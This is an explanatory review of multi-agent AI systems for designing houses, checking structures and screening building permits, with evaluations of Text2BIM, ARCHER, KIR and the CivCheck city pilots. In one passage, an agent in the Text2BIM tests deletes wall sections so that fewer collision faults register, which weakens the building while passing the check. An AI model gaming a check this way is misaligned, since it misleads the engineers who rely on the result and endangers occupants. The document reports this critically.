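Researchers who plant a fault know where the trouble began, but after an ordinary failure somebody has to work that out, and there may be several right answers. The two-storey house would have been legal if the zoning agent had sent the rules for both one and two storeys, if the design agent had asked about the condition, or if the scheduler had repeated the zoning check. Any one of these changes would have prevented the failure, so it cannot be attributed to one step alone.

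Hou, Pitre and colleagues (2026), in *EDGE*, therefore look for several linked errors in each trace. They first collect labelled traces and ask which types of error tend to lead to which others. For a possible link from error A to error B, they calculate two numbers:

- **Order:** of the traces where both errors occur, the share in which A comes first
- **Increase:** how much more often B occurs in traces with A than in traces without it

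The strength of the link between two errors is √(order × increase). Suppose 40 of 100 failed house projects contain an outdated drawing. A wrong estimate appears in 30 of those 40 and in 6 of the other 60, so the increase is 75% − 10% = 65 percentage points. If the outdated drawing came before the wrong estimate in 27 of the 30 projects with both errors, the order is 0.9 and the strength is √(0.9 × 0.65) ≈ 0.76.

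Two errors can be linked because a third one causes both, so Hou and colleagues test the more promising links by intervention. To test whether error A leads to error B, a model rewrites the step that contains A, the run continues from there, and another model judges whether B still occurs. A third model then uses the links to diagnose new traces. It first lists errors, then looks again for others that usually follow from them.

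The method finds more errors but often fails to locate them. The best result in the main test came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, now an older model, on traces of general research tasks. Its F1, a score that combines how many of the errors a model finds with how many of its findings are right, rose from 33.5 to 42.1. The share of errors it identified with both the right type and the exact place rose only from 13.7% to 15.3%. On long programming traces, that share was 2%. The links also improved the F1 of two newer models, GPT-5 and Qwen3.6, in every test.

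The intervention can also miss a real cause, because Hou and colleagues freeze the results of all tool calls to keep the comparison clean. If the cost agent gets its total from a pricing program, correcting the drawing would leave that total unchanged, and the test would wrongly suggest that the drawing had not affected the estimate.

On 393 traces from MAST, no model in Hou and colleagues' main comparison matched the existing labels as often as a program that always answered "no" when asked whether a type of failure was present. That program scores 69.5%, because most types are absent from most traces. The comparison is harsh, since the program never finds an error, but it is a reason to be careful with any count of failures that relies on a model's reading of the traces.

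One obstacle to better tools is that people have to label long traces by hand. *Aegis* avoids this by planting errors in successful runs, which has produced 9,533 examples where the faulty agent and the type of error are known. A tool trained on these examples will do well on real failures only to the extent that real errors resemble planted ones.

### Should code or a model run the schedule?

When so many faults pass unnoticed from step to step, it matters what decides which step comes next. Qi and colleagues want ordinary code to control loops, order and stopping. They give the example of an agent that must fetch eight web pages, summarise each one and write a report. A model in charge of the loop may fetch the first page twice, skip the fifth, or write the report too soon. Three lines of code would visit every page exactly once. A better model would make these mistakes less often, but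 in their view only code can rule them out.

They tested the idea on OSWorld, which measures how well agents operate a computer through its screen. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, their system completed 86.8% of the tasks in at most 15 steps, while the same model had scored 72.1% on the public leaderboard with up to 100 steps. The two systems may differ in more than what controls the loop, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from the code.

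The usual objection is that nobody can write the plan for open-ended work in advance. Qi and colleagues accept this for research and brainstorming with no known stages. For less open-ended work, they propose a compromise in which code sets the limits and a model chooses within them. For example, a search for security flaws could run as a loop with a maximum number of steps and a fixed stopping test, while the model decides where to look next.

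Chen and colleagues' routing test shows how a scheduler written in code can fail. They wrote 26 short cases and asked different schedulers to choose one of four ways to handle each. A scheduler that followed keywords and flags got all 16 ordinary cases right and all ten misleading ones wrong. Claude got all 26 right. But a simple program that compared the words of the full task description with examples also got all ten misleading cases right, and missed only a few of the others. The keyword scheduler failed because it relied on keywords and flags instead of the full description, which a programmer can fix.

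For the house, the compromise seems better than either extreme. Code would enforce the zoning check and the owner's approval, and a model could add tasks for surprises such as the sewer pipe. Any new task would have to pass the same fixed checks.

### Two agents and one drawing

Agents can spoil one another's work even when the tasks are in the right order. Suppose the stairs in the 32-by-18-foot house are too cramped, and the design agent widens the plan to 34 feet, the most that 8-foot side yards allow. The cost agent, which has already opened the old drawing, prices the 32-foot house at $246,860 and reports that the project is within budget. The 34-foot house has a footprint of 612 square feet and a floor area of 1,224 square feet, and costs $259,820 by the same formula. Both agents did their jobs correctly, but the application would combine the drawing of the 34-foot house with the price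 of the 32-foot one.

The cost agent could also read the building model halfway through the change. If it read the new footprint but the old floor area, it would calculate a price of $249,020, which is under the limit but is for a house that matches neither the old design nor the new one.

*Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban and colleagues, 2027) argues that such failures come from schedulers that track which task follows which, but not what each task reads and writes. In one example, four agents remove an outdated option from Django, a widely used toolkit for websites. One agent changes the central component, and the other three then update the code that depends on it. Two of those three edit the same test file, and one overwrites the other's changes without warning. The tests may still pass, because the lost changes included those needed to test the new code properly. Another problem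 appears only at the end, when some code tries to read a value that the first agent deleted.

Databases have had to deal with conflicts like these for decades. Mraz and colleagues borrow their solution and give each task a footprint, made up of everything it reads (*R*) and everything it writes (*W*). Tasks 1 and 2 conflict if

*W*₁ ∩ (*R*₂ ∪ *W*₂) ≠ ∅ or *W*₂ ∩ (*R*₁ ∪ *W*₁) ≠ ∅

Two tasks conflict when one writes something that the other reads or writes. The scheduler must run conflicting tasks one after the other, and can run all others at the same time. The design agent writes the drawing and the cost agent reads it, so they conflict. The structural check and the estimate both read the drawing without changing it, so they can run together.

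In the Django task, running everything in sequence caused no errors. Running tasks in parallel according to the original plan took about 40% less time but broke the code. Mraz and colleagues then showed the failed plan to the planning agent, which found the missing dependencies and wrote a new plan. This one succeeded and took about 19% less time than working in sequence (a speedup of 1.23 times). They tested only four programming tasks, with five runs each, and the planner had already seen what went wrong. In practice, an agent's footprint is also hard to know beforehand because the agent decides what to read as it works. Mraz and colleagues suggest recording everything the agent sees through its inputs and tool calls.

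The design agent could work on a private copy of the drawing and release it only when the change is complete, so that no other agent sees a partial change. The version check from the zoning example would then reject an estimate made from an older drawing. Redoing the estimate would add little time, since an estimate takes 5 minutes and a design takes 40.

### Schedulers that repair their own runs

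*Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (Suresh Babu and Agrawal, 2026) describes a self-healing scheduler, which tries to recover from faults automatically. It monitors for signs of trouble, infers the cause, chooses a matching repair and checks the result. If the price database doesn't respond, the scheduler waits and tries again. If the prices are out of date, it fetches new ones, and if two sources disagree, it checks a third. A fixed budget limits the number of repairs.

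They compared it with simpler methods on 100 invented tasks, with simulated tools and no live language model.

| Method | Success overall | Success with frequent faults | Success with one repair attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery | 70.1% | 49.3% | – |
| Retry the failed step | 94.5% | 86.7% | 85.3% |
| Plan again from the start | 93.8% | 85.2% | 88.2% |
| Self-healing | 98.8% | 97.3% | 94.0% |

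Simple retries produced most of the improvement over having no recovery. Choosing the right repair mattered most when faults were frequent or the scheduler had only one attempt. In a separate test with faults in every condition, success fell from 99.3% to 95.7% when Suresh Babu and Agrawal removed the part that infers a fault's cause.

Those faults all produced some visible sign. In another test, the tools returned plausible but wrong answers, and the self-healing scheduler passed on a wrong result 17.6% of the time without its final checker and never with it. The result with the checker is better than Chen and colleagues' agents achieved with hidden faults, but the checker's test was easier because its designers also devised the tasks, the correct answers and the kinds of fault. Chen and colleagues tested their own repair method, which worked from trusted earlier results, and found that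 most of its benefit came from being told which results to trust.

When Suresh Babu and Agrawal added a live model, every method completed all 30 of its runs, so the test could not show whether self-healing led to more successes. With the checker off, the score was 29 out of 30 instead of 30, a difference that could easily be chance.

Repairs are also riskier when a step changes something outside the chain. If the town's portal stops responding just after the chain submits the permit application, a scheduler that retries may file it twice. The scheduler can safely repeat a search of the land records, but it should check whether the first filing arrived before submitting another. Suresh Babu and Agrawal recommend stronger checks, and possibly human confirmation, for steps that cannot be undone.

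## Prototypes that design buildings

The design agent in the invented house example only had to describe a floor plan, but a working one has to produce a file that other agents, and eventually builders, can use. In a building information model, doors and windows belong to a wall, so they should move when it moves. Design programs exchange these models in a common format called Industry Foundation Classes (IFC). The structural agent also has to deliver calculations that an engineer can follow from the loads, to the forces and movements they cause, to the limits in the building code. The engineer needs to see the inputs as well as the result, because a correct calculation for the wrong span is useless.

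Agents can produce plausible structural work long before they can do it correctly. *StructureClaw* (Qin, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gave nine language models 50 standard structural tasks, such as analysing a steel frame. With only general instructions, the agents produced a structural model in 87% of runs, but the model matched the reference structure in only 25%, and the whole task was correct in 22%. Specialised instructions and stricter validation raised the share of fully correct runs to 82.9%. Most prototypes go further and use a loop in which agents propose a design, ordinary software checks it, and the agents revise it until it passes.

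### From a sentence to a building model

Du, Esser and colleagues (2024), in *Text2BIM*, describe a system from the Technical University of Munich that works this way. The journal version, *Text2BIM* (2026), appeared in March 2026. One of their requests was for a two-storey hotel with eight rooms on each floor, a corridor 4 metres wide, brick walls and a wooden pitched roof. The system handles a request like this in six steps:

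1. An "instruction enhancer" agent reads the request and the list of available drawing commands. If it needs a floor plan, it asks an architect agent.
2. The architect agent writes the plan as text, with coordinates in millimetres. The hotel became a rectangle of 32,000 by 16,000, with the corners of every room and the position of every door and window.
3. The instruction enhancer turns the plan into detailed instructions, and a programmer agent writes Python code that follows them. The code can call 26 functions, such as `create_wall`, which operate the design program Vectorworks.
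4. An interpreter runs the code. If the code fails, the programmer agent gets the error message and up to three attempts to fix it.
5. Solibri, a commercial model checker, tests the exported IFC file against 30 rules. They cover such things as overlapping doors, missing data and roofs that rest on nothing.
6. A reviewer agent reads the checker's report and suggests repairs, the programmer agent changes the code, and Solibri checks the new version. If faults remain after three rounds, a person takes over.

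In the hotel example, the loop recovered information that the agents had lost in a handoff. The architect agent had listed the corners of all the rooms, but the code drew only the walls. Software doesn't treat a space between walls as a room until somebody defines it as one, so Solibri reported that the model had no rooms. The reviewer agent then proposed code to add them.

A worse fault in the same code is that the hotel has no entrance, because every door leads from a room to the corridor. The 26 functions also can't draw stairs, so nobody could reach the upper floor. Yet when Du and colleagues tested this request, the final hotel passed all 30 rules in all nine runs.

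### What the 30 rules missed

The tests ran each of 25 requests three times per language model, using o4-mini-high, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all 2025 models well behind the current ones. The finished buildings passed 97% to 99% of the rules on average, depending on the language model. But with each model, only 11 to 13 of the 25 requests produced buildings that passed every rule in all three runs.

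With Claude and Gemini, the loop removed about 70% of the faults Solibri found. It worked well when there was one obvious repair, such as lowering a floating roof onto the walls, but did worse when two walls crossed and the agent had to decide which to move and where. In complicated buildings, the number of faults sometimes rose after a round of repairs because a part the agent had moved or added collided with something else.

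In one building, the upper floors had overlapping walls, doors and windows, and the agent deleted parts of the walls to fix them. This reduced the number of faults but weakened the structure. Deleting walls is an easy way to pass a check that counts collisions, so a second check could compare the rooms and load-bearing walls before and after each repair.

Du and colleagues also asked four experts with one to five years of experience to rate 75 of the buildings. The experts found that most of them followed the requests, though all three language models made mistakes on layouts with many rooms. The buildings did much worse as real projects. Some had walls that were too thin, long roof overhangs without support, or floors whose connections could not carry the load. However, the experts found a few of Gemini's floor plans surprisingly realistic. Buildings with these faults could still pass the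 automated checks because Du and colleagues chose rules that catch basic modelling errors and left out building codes. They present the system as a way to produce early drafts. If the owner's cost agent priced the two-storey house from such a draft, it would miss the $6,000 stairs.

Newer tests suggest that agents still struggle to work with building models. *BIM-Edit* (2026) has 324 tasks that involve changing an existing IFC model. According to *Pano2BIM* (2026), the best language model scored about 50% on average for geometry, data and the connections between parts, but no model fully solved more than 3.4% of the tasks (about 11). *BIBIMBAP* (2026), a benchmark from November, found that language models can often carry out simple actions when the request gives all the dimensions, but frequently fail when they have to work out the geometry or keep parts correctly connected. Widening the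 house from 32 to 34 feet is such a task, because the floors, the roof and several walls have to change together. BIM-Edit came out in June 2026, so current leading models may do better.

### Leaving the calculations to software

Structural design suits the generate-check-revise loop better, because software can calculate whether a beam is strong enough. *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework for code-compliant structural design* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one such loop, built with five agents. The first turns a request into a structure type, materials and dimensions. The others run the analysis, score the design, make the drawings and write the report. A scheduler passes the results between them in fixed fields.

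A finite-element program, not the language model, does the mechanics. It divides the structure into small pieces and calculates how they move under load, which gives the forces and the sag. Ordinary code then compares the results with the limits in Chinese design standards. Before the calculation starts, the user sees a sketch of the structure with its supports and loads, which is meant to reveal misread requests. If an agent mistook the length of one span for the length of the whole beam, for example, the finite-element program would analyse the wrong beam without reporting an error.

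The floor of the invented house shows what such a check involves. An evenly loaded beam that rests on a support at each end sags in the middle by

sag = 5*wL*⁴ / (384*EI*)

where *w* is the load per unit of length, *L* the span, *E* the stiffness of the material, and *I* a measure of how well the cross-section resists bending. For a rectangular joist, *I* grows with the cube of its depth. Luo and colleagues' checker allows such a beam to sag by at most *L*/250.

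If the joists exactly met this limit at a 16-foot span, they would sag (18/16)⁴ ≈ 1.60 times as much at 18 feet. The limit would be only 1.125 times as large, so the floor would sag 42% more than the code allows. Making the joists 12.5% deeper, for example 11.25 inches instead of 10, would fix it.

When a design breaks a limit, the scheduler sends the design agent a list of the violations, their sizes, and which way to change the design. Here, the message would include the 42% and an instruction to use deeper joists or a stiffer material. The agent then changes the design and the software recalculates everything, repeating this up to ten times.

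A design that passes can still trigger another round. The evaluation agent scores it for safety, economy, structural efficiency and sustainability. If the total is below 70 out of 100, or if safety or economy is too low, the design agent proposes three alternatives. The software analyses each of them, and in the automated tests the highest-scoring one was selected. When the safety score is low, the agent is not allowed to choose smaller beams or weaker materials to save money.

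### What the loop added

Luo and colleagues tested 44 cases: 29 beams, six trusses and nine frames of two to four storeys. In the main tests, they used DeepSeek V4 and ran each case five or ten times.

| Set-up | Designs that met the code | Average material used |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt, no tools | 56.8% | 1.423 m³ |
| One agent with tools | 56.8% | 1.423 m³ |
| Five agents, no loops | 56.8% | 1.423 m³ |
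| Five agents with both loops | 98.6% | 1.341 m³ |

Giving the language model tools or other agents to work with made no difference until the system used the results of the check to revise the design. In a smaller test on nine cases, removing only the code-repair loop reduced compliance from 100% to 71.1%. Removing only the quality loop left compliance at 100% but lowered the average score from 72.4 to 67.5.

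The improvement came from the harder structures, the trusses and frames, all of which violated the building code without the loops. With the loops, all the trusses and 93.3% of the frame runs passed. The six failed frames needed a different layout, but the loops could only change sizes and materials. In each case, the system marked the design as failed and left the decision to the engineer, which is much better than delivering a bad frame without warning.

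The 98.6% is partly a product of the method, because the checker that scores the result is the same one that keeps the loop running until it finds no violations. A second checker with different rules might find more faults. Luo and colleagues' tables are also inconsistent about which beams started out too small, so it is unclear how much each loop contributed in those cases. None of the four set-ups was an ordinary program that tries deeper beams until one passes. For problems this simple, such a program might do as well without a language model. The model's main contribution may be to turn the user's request into a structure to analyse.

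*Automating Structural Engineering Workflows with Large Language Model Agents* (Liang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier system, MASSE, which assesses warehouse storage racks. Analyst agents collect the loads and the relevant parts of the building code, engineer agents calculate the forces on the rack and its strength, and a safety manager agent decides whether the rack is adequate. In one example, this agent rejected a rack because a beam was too weak and recommended a stronger beam or less cargo. Luo and colleagues' system would make the change itself and repeat the calculation.

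MASSE provides evidence that agents work better together when they have both a shared memory and a fixed message format. With GPT-4o, an old model, its overall score was 47.1 when the agents had neither. Adding only the memory raised the score to 50.6, and adding only the format raised it to 50.1, but adding both raised it to 82.7. A likely reason is that the next agent needs a result to be both stored and formatted so that it can find the right number.

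The two systems gave different results on whether a team of agents does better than a single agent. On one rack problem that Liang and colleagues repeated ten times, a single agent always failed and the team always succeeded. Luo and colleagues' single agent met the code as often as their team did without the loops. Half of the single agent's errors on the rack problem involved dependencies between steps. Racks may require longer sequences of tool calls than single beams do, and the older models were probably worse at keeping track of them. The rack result comes from only one problem, which is too little evidence to settle the question.

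MASSE finished a rack task in about two minutes, while eleven experienced engineers took an average of 132 minutes. An engineer's review would add to those two minutes, and some earthquake-prone regions require an engineer to certify the report. Liang and colleagues claim in their abstract that MASSE enables "immediate deployment in professional environments", but in their ethics statement they warn against using it for any real engineering.

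### Rejecting invalid parts before drawing them

Text2BIM's checker finds faults after the agents have drawn the building. *A Building as a Repository* (Kuklev, 2026) presents KIR, a language for describing buildings that lets software reject many faults before they reach the design program. KIR is typed, so every value has a declared kind. For example, a door must belong to a wall, so the software rejects a door that an agent attaches to a storey.

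Suppose an agent asks for walls on "Level 1" of a building whose storeys are called "Ground Floor" and "First Floor". Code that takes the first match could put the walls on the wrong storey without raising an error. KIR rejects the request and returns the two names, so the agent can correct the request.

When several agents share one drawing, KIR also prevents them from overwriting a newer version with a change based on an outdated one. If the connection drops while the design program is drawing a wall, KIR marks the result as unconfirmed and requires a check before another attempt, so the building doesn't end up with two walls in the same place. It also records whether an agent chose a value or the software filled it in, so an engineer could see, for example, that nobody had chosen a ceiling height of 3 metres.

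Kuklev tested the software on one valid program and 41 variations, most of them faulty. It rejected 29 of the 42 and accepted 13, three of which had real defects. In one, the agent had selected a component that did not exist, an error that KIR leaves for a later check during drawing. In the other two, someone had apparently written metres where KIR expects millimetres, which produced a wall 3 millimetres high and a storey 3 millimetres above the ground. The software recognised 3 millimetres as a length but had no rule about sensible wall heights. For the same reason, KIR would accept the illegal 36-foot-wide house unless somebody had added the town's side-yard rule.

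A separate part of KIR checks whether a building is fit to live in. On a demonstration house, it could apply only seven of its 20 rules. It listed the other 13 as not evaluated and gave a reason for each. This list is more useful to an engineer than a bare pass, which could mean either that the house met a rule or that the software never applied it.

It is not yet clear whether agents design better buildings with KIR than by writing code for the design program directly. Kuklev has planned that comparison but not run it. He expects KIR to help because a repair loop can fix code that crashes but not code that runs and does the wrong thing. But as he acknowledges, current models write code for the design program well, and KIR limits them to 83 operations.

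### From a passed check to a building

The four prototypes have had very different tests.

| Prototype | Test | Scoring | Part played by engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text2BIM | 25 requests for early designs | 30 software rules and four experts | One expert held structural engineering licences |
| Closed-loop framework | 44 beams, trusses and frames | The checker that drives the loop | No review yet |
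| MASSE | Storage-rack problems from real projects | Comparison with known solutions | Eleven engineers did one task for a time comparison |
| KIR | 42 short programs | Results the developer expected beforehand | No user study yet |

Liang and colleagues may also have tested MASSE on only ten problems. The data set has 100, but they report 100 runs, with ten runs per problem.

All these cases are much simpler than a complete building. *A Novel Multi-Agent Architecture to Reduce Hallucinations of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that existing agent systems usually handle structural tasks that take only a few steps, while realistic tasks often take hundreds or thousands. By the *pⁿ* formula, an agent that gets 99.9% of steps right would complete 500 steps without an error only 61% of the time.

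Of the four papers, Text2BIM came closest to a professional review, but the licensed engineer who rated its buildings was judging early drafts without structural calculations. Luo and colleagues leave a blind comparison by registered engineers to future work. None of the four papers reports that a building has been constructed from the agents' designs.

A design that passes its checks may still break a local rule that the checks leave out. A legal design may have dark bedrooms or a kitchen that people have to cross to reach the bathroom. Even a good design can be hard to build if the joists aren't available in the right length or the builders can't reach a connection to tighten its bolts. Software can test for some of these problems, but only if somebody thinks of them beforehand.

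Repeated optimisation can make an incomplete checker more dangerous. In Luo and colleagues' test, the loops cut average material use by about 6%, and the average of the designs' lowest safety factors fell from 10.4 to 6.7. That is sensible if the checker includes every load that matters, since the first designs were often heavier than necessary. But a heavier beam also gives some protection against a load the checker omits, such as a bathtub on the upper floor. An engineer reviewing a design from such a loop should therefore start with the list of loads, because the loop has already checked the arithmetic but cannot detect a missing load.

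## Prototypes and pilots for permits and budgets

A house that passes every structural check still needs a permit and the money to build it. To get the permit, the applicant finds the rules that apply to the lot, prepares the forms and drawings, and answers the authority's comments. The authority checks that the application is complete, compares the plans with the codes, decides on exceptions, and issues the permit. The owner's AI agents could do most of the applicant's work, but they can only predict the authority's decisions.

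| Step | Who does it | What software can settle | What needs a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the rules | Applicant | Where the current wording is | Whether an unusual lot falls under another rule |
| Preparing the application | Applicant | Missing fields, signatures and sheets | Whether the contents are true |
| Answering comments | Applicant | Corrections with one clear fix | Choices that change the design |
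| Intake screening | Authority | Whether the usual documents are there | Waiving a document the project doesn't need |
| Plan review | Authority | Dimensions, counts and areas | Ambiguous rules and unusual sites |
| Issuing the permit | Authority | Whether every approval is on file | The decision itself |

Finding the rules is hard mainly because every town has its own. Schlosser (2026), in *Seattle software engineer turned general contractor built an AI guide*, describes a free website with 457 rules from 80 jurisdictions around Seattle. It links each rule to the city's exact wording, so readers can see conditions that a summary might drop, such as "one-storey houses only". But the site averages fewer than six rules per jurisdiction, so it can answer little beyond common questions.

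### Turning a regulation into a program

*ARCHER* (Anand, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes an approach from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority to checking whether building plans meet a rule. Agents write a checking program once, and ordinary software then runs it on every building. A language model asked to check each plan directly might give a different answer the next day, and nobody could see exactly how it had measured the plan.

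Even a short rule leaves room for interpretation. One example rule requires parking spaces to be 2.4 metres wide and 4.8 metres long. In a building model, a parking space may be a solid block, a set of painted lines, or an object with its length typed in, and each has to be measured differently. Anand and colleagues compare four methods, and all four fail when a column juts into the space.

Experts therefore do two things before the agents start. They rewrite the regulation as a flow chart, which sets out the exemptions and the cases that need a person. They also label the relevant parts of a sample building with the correct results. A part can pass, fail or be exempt. It can also get an alert, if the building model lacks necessary data, or a request for a manual check, if geometry alone can't settle the matter. The agents then work in a loop:

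1. A planner agent writes a plan for the program.
2. A generator agent writes the program in Python.
3. An evaluator agent runs it on the sample building, compares the results with the experts' labels and explains what to fix.
4. The generator revises the program until it matches every label or the loop reaches 30 rounds. If the plan itself is at fault, the evaluator can ask for a new one, up to twice.

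Fixed code decides which agent goes next. The finished program is a deterministic check and no longer needs a language model.

For each of the ten rules in the test, the finished program checked a second building that the agents had never seen. These buildings often included a trap. One parking space, for example, lay on a floor sloping at 25 degrees. Its true length was 5.05 metres, which is legal, but a program that measured it from the floor plan would get only 5.05 × cos 25° ≈ 4.58 metres and wrongly reject it.

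Anand and colleagues scored the programs by what they call union accuracy:

union accuracy = parts with the right label / parts that the program or the experts labelled

Suppose experts label the four yards around a house, and the program labels three correctly but misses the fourth. It scores 75%, because missed yards count as errors. This is a sensible way to score a permit checker, since missing a yard can hide a violation just as measuring it badly can.

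| Model | One agent with test feedback | ARCHER | Cost per rule with ARCHER |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.7% | 97.6% | $4.59 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 57.3% | 95.4% | $1.20 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, compressed to run on one small machine | 17.2% | 55.6% | $0.56 |

The team scored only three points higher than a single agent that could see its test results when both used GPT-5.5, but 38 points higher when both used DeepSeek-v4-flash. The larger gain matters to an authority that has to keep confidential designs on its own servers. The fixed loop also beat a version in which a model chose the order of the agents, by 0.8 to 24.5 points across all four models in the study.

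The cost per rule varied widely around the average. With GPT-5.5, a rule about motorcycle parking cost $0.57 and a rule about the clear width of staircases cost $24.35, because the agents needed many more rounds to deal with railings and rotated stairs. GPT-5.4 Mini has a lower price per token, but it used so many more tokens than GPT-5.5 that it cost nearly as much per rule ($4.00), and it was about six points less accurate.

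The accuracy figures are probably somewhat optimistic. Anand and colleagues scored the best version of each program, which their formula picks by its results on the second building. An authority with a new building would not have those results to choose by. Some tests were also very small, and one rule had only seven doors to check. The costs leave out the experts' time, and one hour of it would probably cost more than the tokens.

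A planner who doesn't write code can check the flow chart and the labelled results, but needs an engineer to check the programs because they are hundreds of lines long. Each program also handles only one rule, so it would not detect a contradiction between two rules.

For the invented house, the town's planner would draw a flow chart in which one storey leads to side yards of 5 feet and two storeys to 8 feet. The finished program would count the storeys in the drawing and reject the 36-foot-wide design. The program would never read the zoning agent's handoff, so nothing written there could change the result.

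### Sending the numbers to an official tool

Official software already exists for checking some rules. COMcheck, from the US Department of Energy, checks whether commercial buildings and high-rise housing meet energy codes. In *Automatic Building Code Review*, Wan, Xu and colleagues (2025) connected an agent to COMcheck through the Model Context Protocol. The agent extracts data such as areas and insulation values from the building files, converts the units and sends the numbers to COMcheck, which does the calculation.

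They compared this with two other methods by asking how much lighting power a 2022 US energy standard allows in a 500-square-metre bank. The right answer is 3,019 watts. Models that answered from memory or from the text of the standard only sometimes gave that figure, and their other answers included 5,400, 5,500 and 7,585 watts. Several of the larger models used an appendix meant for rating a building's overall performance instead of the table of design allowances. A designer who relied on the highest answer could install two and a half times as much lighting power as the standard allows.

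The agent with access to COMcheck gave 3,019 watts every time. The test covered only one question and used models from 2025, so it is weak evidence of how often a current model would choose the wrong table. The official tool's advantage doesn't depend on the model's knowledge of the standard, though, since the agent only has to supply the right inputs.

Those inputs can still be wrong. Wan and colleagues point out that the metric and imperial editions of the standard are not exactly equivalent. A limit of 25,000 square feet (about 2,323 square metres) in the imperial edition is 2,300 square metres in the metric one, so a building of 2,310 square metres is above the limit in the metric edition but below it in the imperial one. An agent that only converts the units could apply the wrong rule, and COMcheck would then calculate a precise answer based on that rule.

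An authority with an official tool should use it, since somebody has already interpreted the code. But COMcheck covers neither a two-bedroom house nor a town's side-yard rules. ARCHER's method is better suited to local rules like these, provided that experts have time to draw the flow charts and label the examples. Asking a model for a verdict takes the least preparation and can cover any rule. Wan and colleagues would use models to explain the code early in a design and leave the formal check to the official tool.

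### What Seattle measured

Several cities have tried a commercial tool called CivCheck, which the software company Clariti bought in 2025 or 2026. It also uses AI to turn drawings and forms into structured data, and fixed rules to check that data. Applicants are meant to use it before they file, and city staff still do their normal reviews.

The City of Seattle's *CivCheck AI Pre-Screening Pilot Report* describes a 2025 test on small homes such as houses and townhouses. The city tested intake screening on 29 applications for which staff had recorded 90 reasons for rejection. CivCheck had no check for 35 of those reasons and found 48 of the other 55, or 87%. That is a good result for the checks it performed, but CivCheck found only 53% of all the reasons, so an applicant who fixed everything it found would still have had nearly half the problems.

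CivCheck also flagged a missing topographic survey in four cases where staff had decided that the project didn't need one. One of these sites had steep slopes, which normally require a survey, but all the work was inside an existing basement, so the intake staff waived the requirement after consulting the city's geotechnical team. A program could include an exception for basements, but only if someone anticipated the need for it.

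For plan review, the city compared CivCheck's results with its reviewers' decisions on 57 applications, covering 1,262 checks. The two agreed on 91.7% of checks. In 6.4%, CivCheck passed something that the reviewer wanted corrected, and in 1.9%, it flagged something that the reviewer approved. On average, CivCheck missed about 1.4 corrections and flagged about 0.4 unnecessary ones per application.

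Seattle calls the 6.4% a false positive rate, but it is a share of all checks, including the many that any tool would pass. The share of necessary corrections that CivCheck missed must be higher. For example, if reviewers wanted corrections in 20% of checks, CivCheck would have missed 6.4 of every 20 corrections, or 32%. A clean report therefore does not guarantee that the owner will get a permit.

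The reviewers' silence was not a reliable sign of agreement either. They gave feedback on only 86 checks, and the city assumed they agreed with CivCheck on the rest, but their final decisions differed from CivCheck's on about 105 checks.

The city estimated the time savings after the test, during which no applicant got a permit faster. It calculated how long applications would have taken if applicants had fixed every error the tool found.

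| Stage | Actual median | Modelled, narrower checks | Modelled, wider checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake screening | 54.5 days | 29 days | 8 days |
| Plan review | 161 days | 146 days | 117 days |

For intake, the narrower version covers the pilot's 34 checks, while the wider one assumes the tool could catch every missing document. Plan review improves less because about six teams review an application at the same time, so each round takes as long as the slowest team. Sequeira's *Some cities turn to AI to speed housing permitting* lists a roughly 50% reduction in intake time among the pilot's findings, but the figure comes from this model.

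Staff and applicants had mixed views. Reviewers complained that the interface was clunky, opened irrelevant documents and could not read text inside images. Structural reviewers were more sceptical than the others, understandably, since only two of the 67 plan checks were structural. Some builders and architects feared that a badly designed tool would become one more hurdle. The city recommended another trial, voluntary for applicants and limited to checking that applications are complete.

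Many of the errors in the sample were the kind an owner's agents could catch before filing. The house covered too much of the lot in 75% of the sampled zoning reviews, and the side yards were wrong in 17%. Carbon monoxide alarms and smoke alarms were each a problem in 44% of the structural and safety reviews.

### Denver, Honolulu and Los Angeles

*Denver considers AI-powered permitting contract* (Colorado Politics, 2026) reports that a Denver official told a council committee that CivCheck had achieved "99% alignment with reviewer expectations" elsewhere and cut reviewers' time by up to 70%. In Seattle, the tool and the reviewers disagreed about 8% of the time, whereas 99% agreement would imply 1%.

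In March 2026, Denver approved a five-year contract for about $4.6 million, or roughly $77 per application at nearly 1,000 applications a month. The city accepts about 38% of applications without problems and wants to reach 80%. Flor Alvidrez, the only council member to vote against the contract, told the council that local architects and developers doubted whether AI could handle complex zoning and unusual sites.

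Honolulu has used CivCheck on real applications. The city and the company told Sequeira that the average house application now goes through 1.4 rounds of review instead of 3.4, and takes 32.5 days instead of 73. Applications that went through CivCheck needed an average of 7.7 corrections, compared with 23.5 for the others.

These differences are large, but CivCheck may not have caused all of them. *How the AI tech required for residential permits works* (Lee, 2026) reports that Honolulu made the tool compulsory for residential permits only from 1 September 2026. Earlier users may have been better-prepared applicants who would have needed fewer corrections anyway. The city also replaced its whole permit system around the same time. A review by the news outlet Honolulu Civil Beat found that the median wait for a new building permit fell by 40% to 2.5 months, but this reflects all the changes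 combined. In an anonymous survey, more than 150 employees, about half the staff, gave almost entirely negative feedback on the new system as a whole, not CivCheck alone.

Honolulu's permitting director, Dawn Takeuchi Apuna, says that applicants account for at least half the time a permit takes. An owner's agent chain could help most with that part. If the city spends half of a 73-day permit waiting for corrections, agents that answered every comment within a day or two could save about a month without any change by the city. The savings would be smaller if a comment required a new structural design or a decision by the owner.

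After the fires of January 2025, Los Angeles turned to a different tool, eCheck, from the Australian company Archistar, which compares uploaded drawings with zoning and building rules. LA County (2025) first offered it to owners of burnt-down houses in two areas, who could attach its report to their permit application. The city's version also checks plans before filing, and City of Los Angeles' *City Launches Beta Testing of AI Tool to Further Expedite Palisades Rebuilding* invited homeowners to submit plans to help train the AI.

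LA County's *Rebuilding Together* (2026), a set of slides from a public workshop, lists what eCheck can test. When owners rebuild roughly the same house, eCheck checks whether the new height and footprint are within the allowed 10% increase over the old ones. It can also check yards, room sizes, windows, stairs and smoke alarms. It can't yet check structural calculations, energy documents, or mechanical, electrical and plumbing plans. A county planner still reviews eCheck's report.

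In an article for Archistar, Gordon explains that most of the burnt-down houses dated from before computer-aided design, so many of the original plans were drawn by hand. This makes it harder to compare a new house with the old one.

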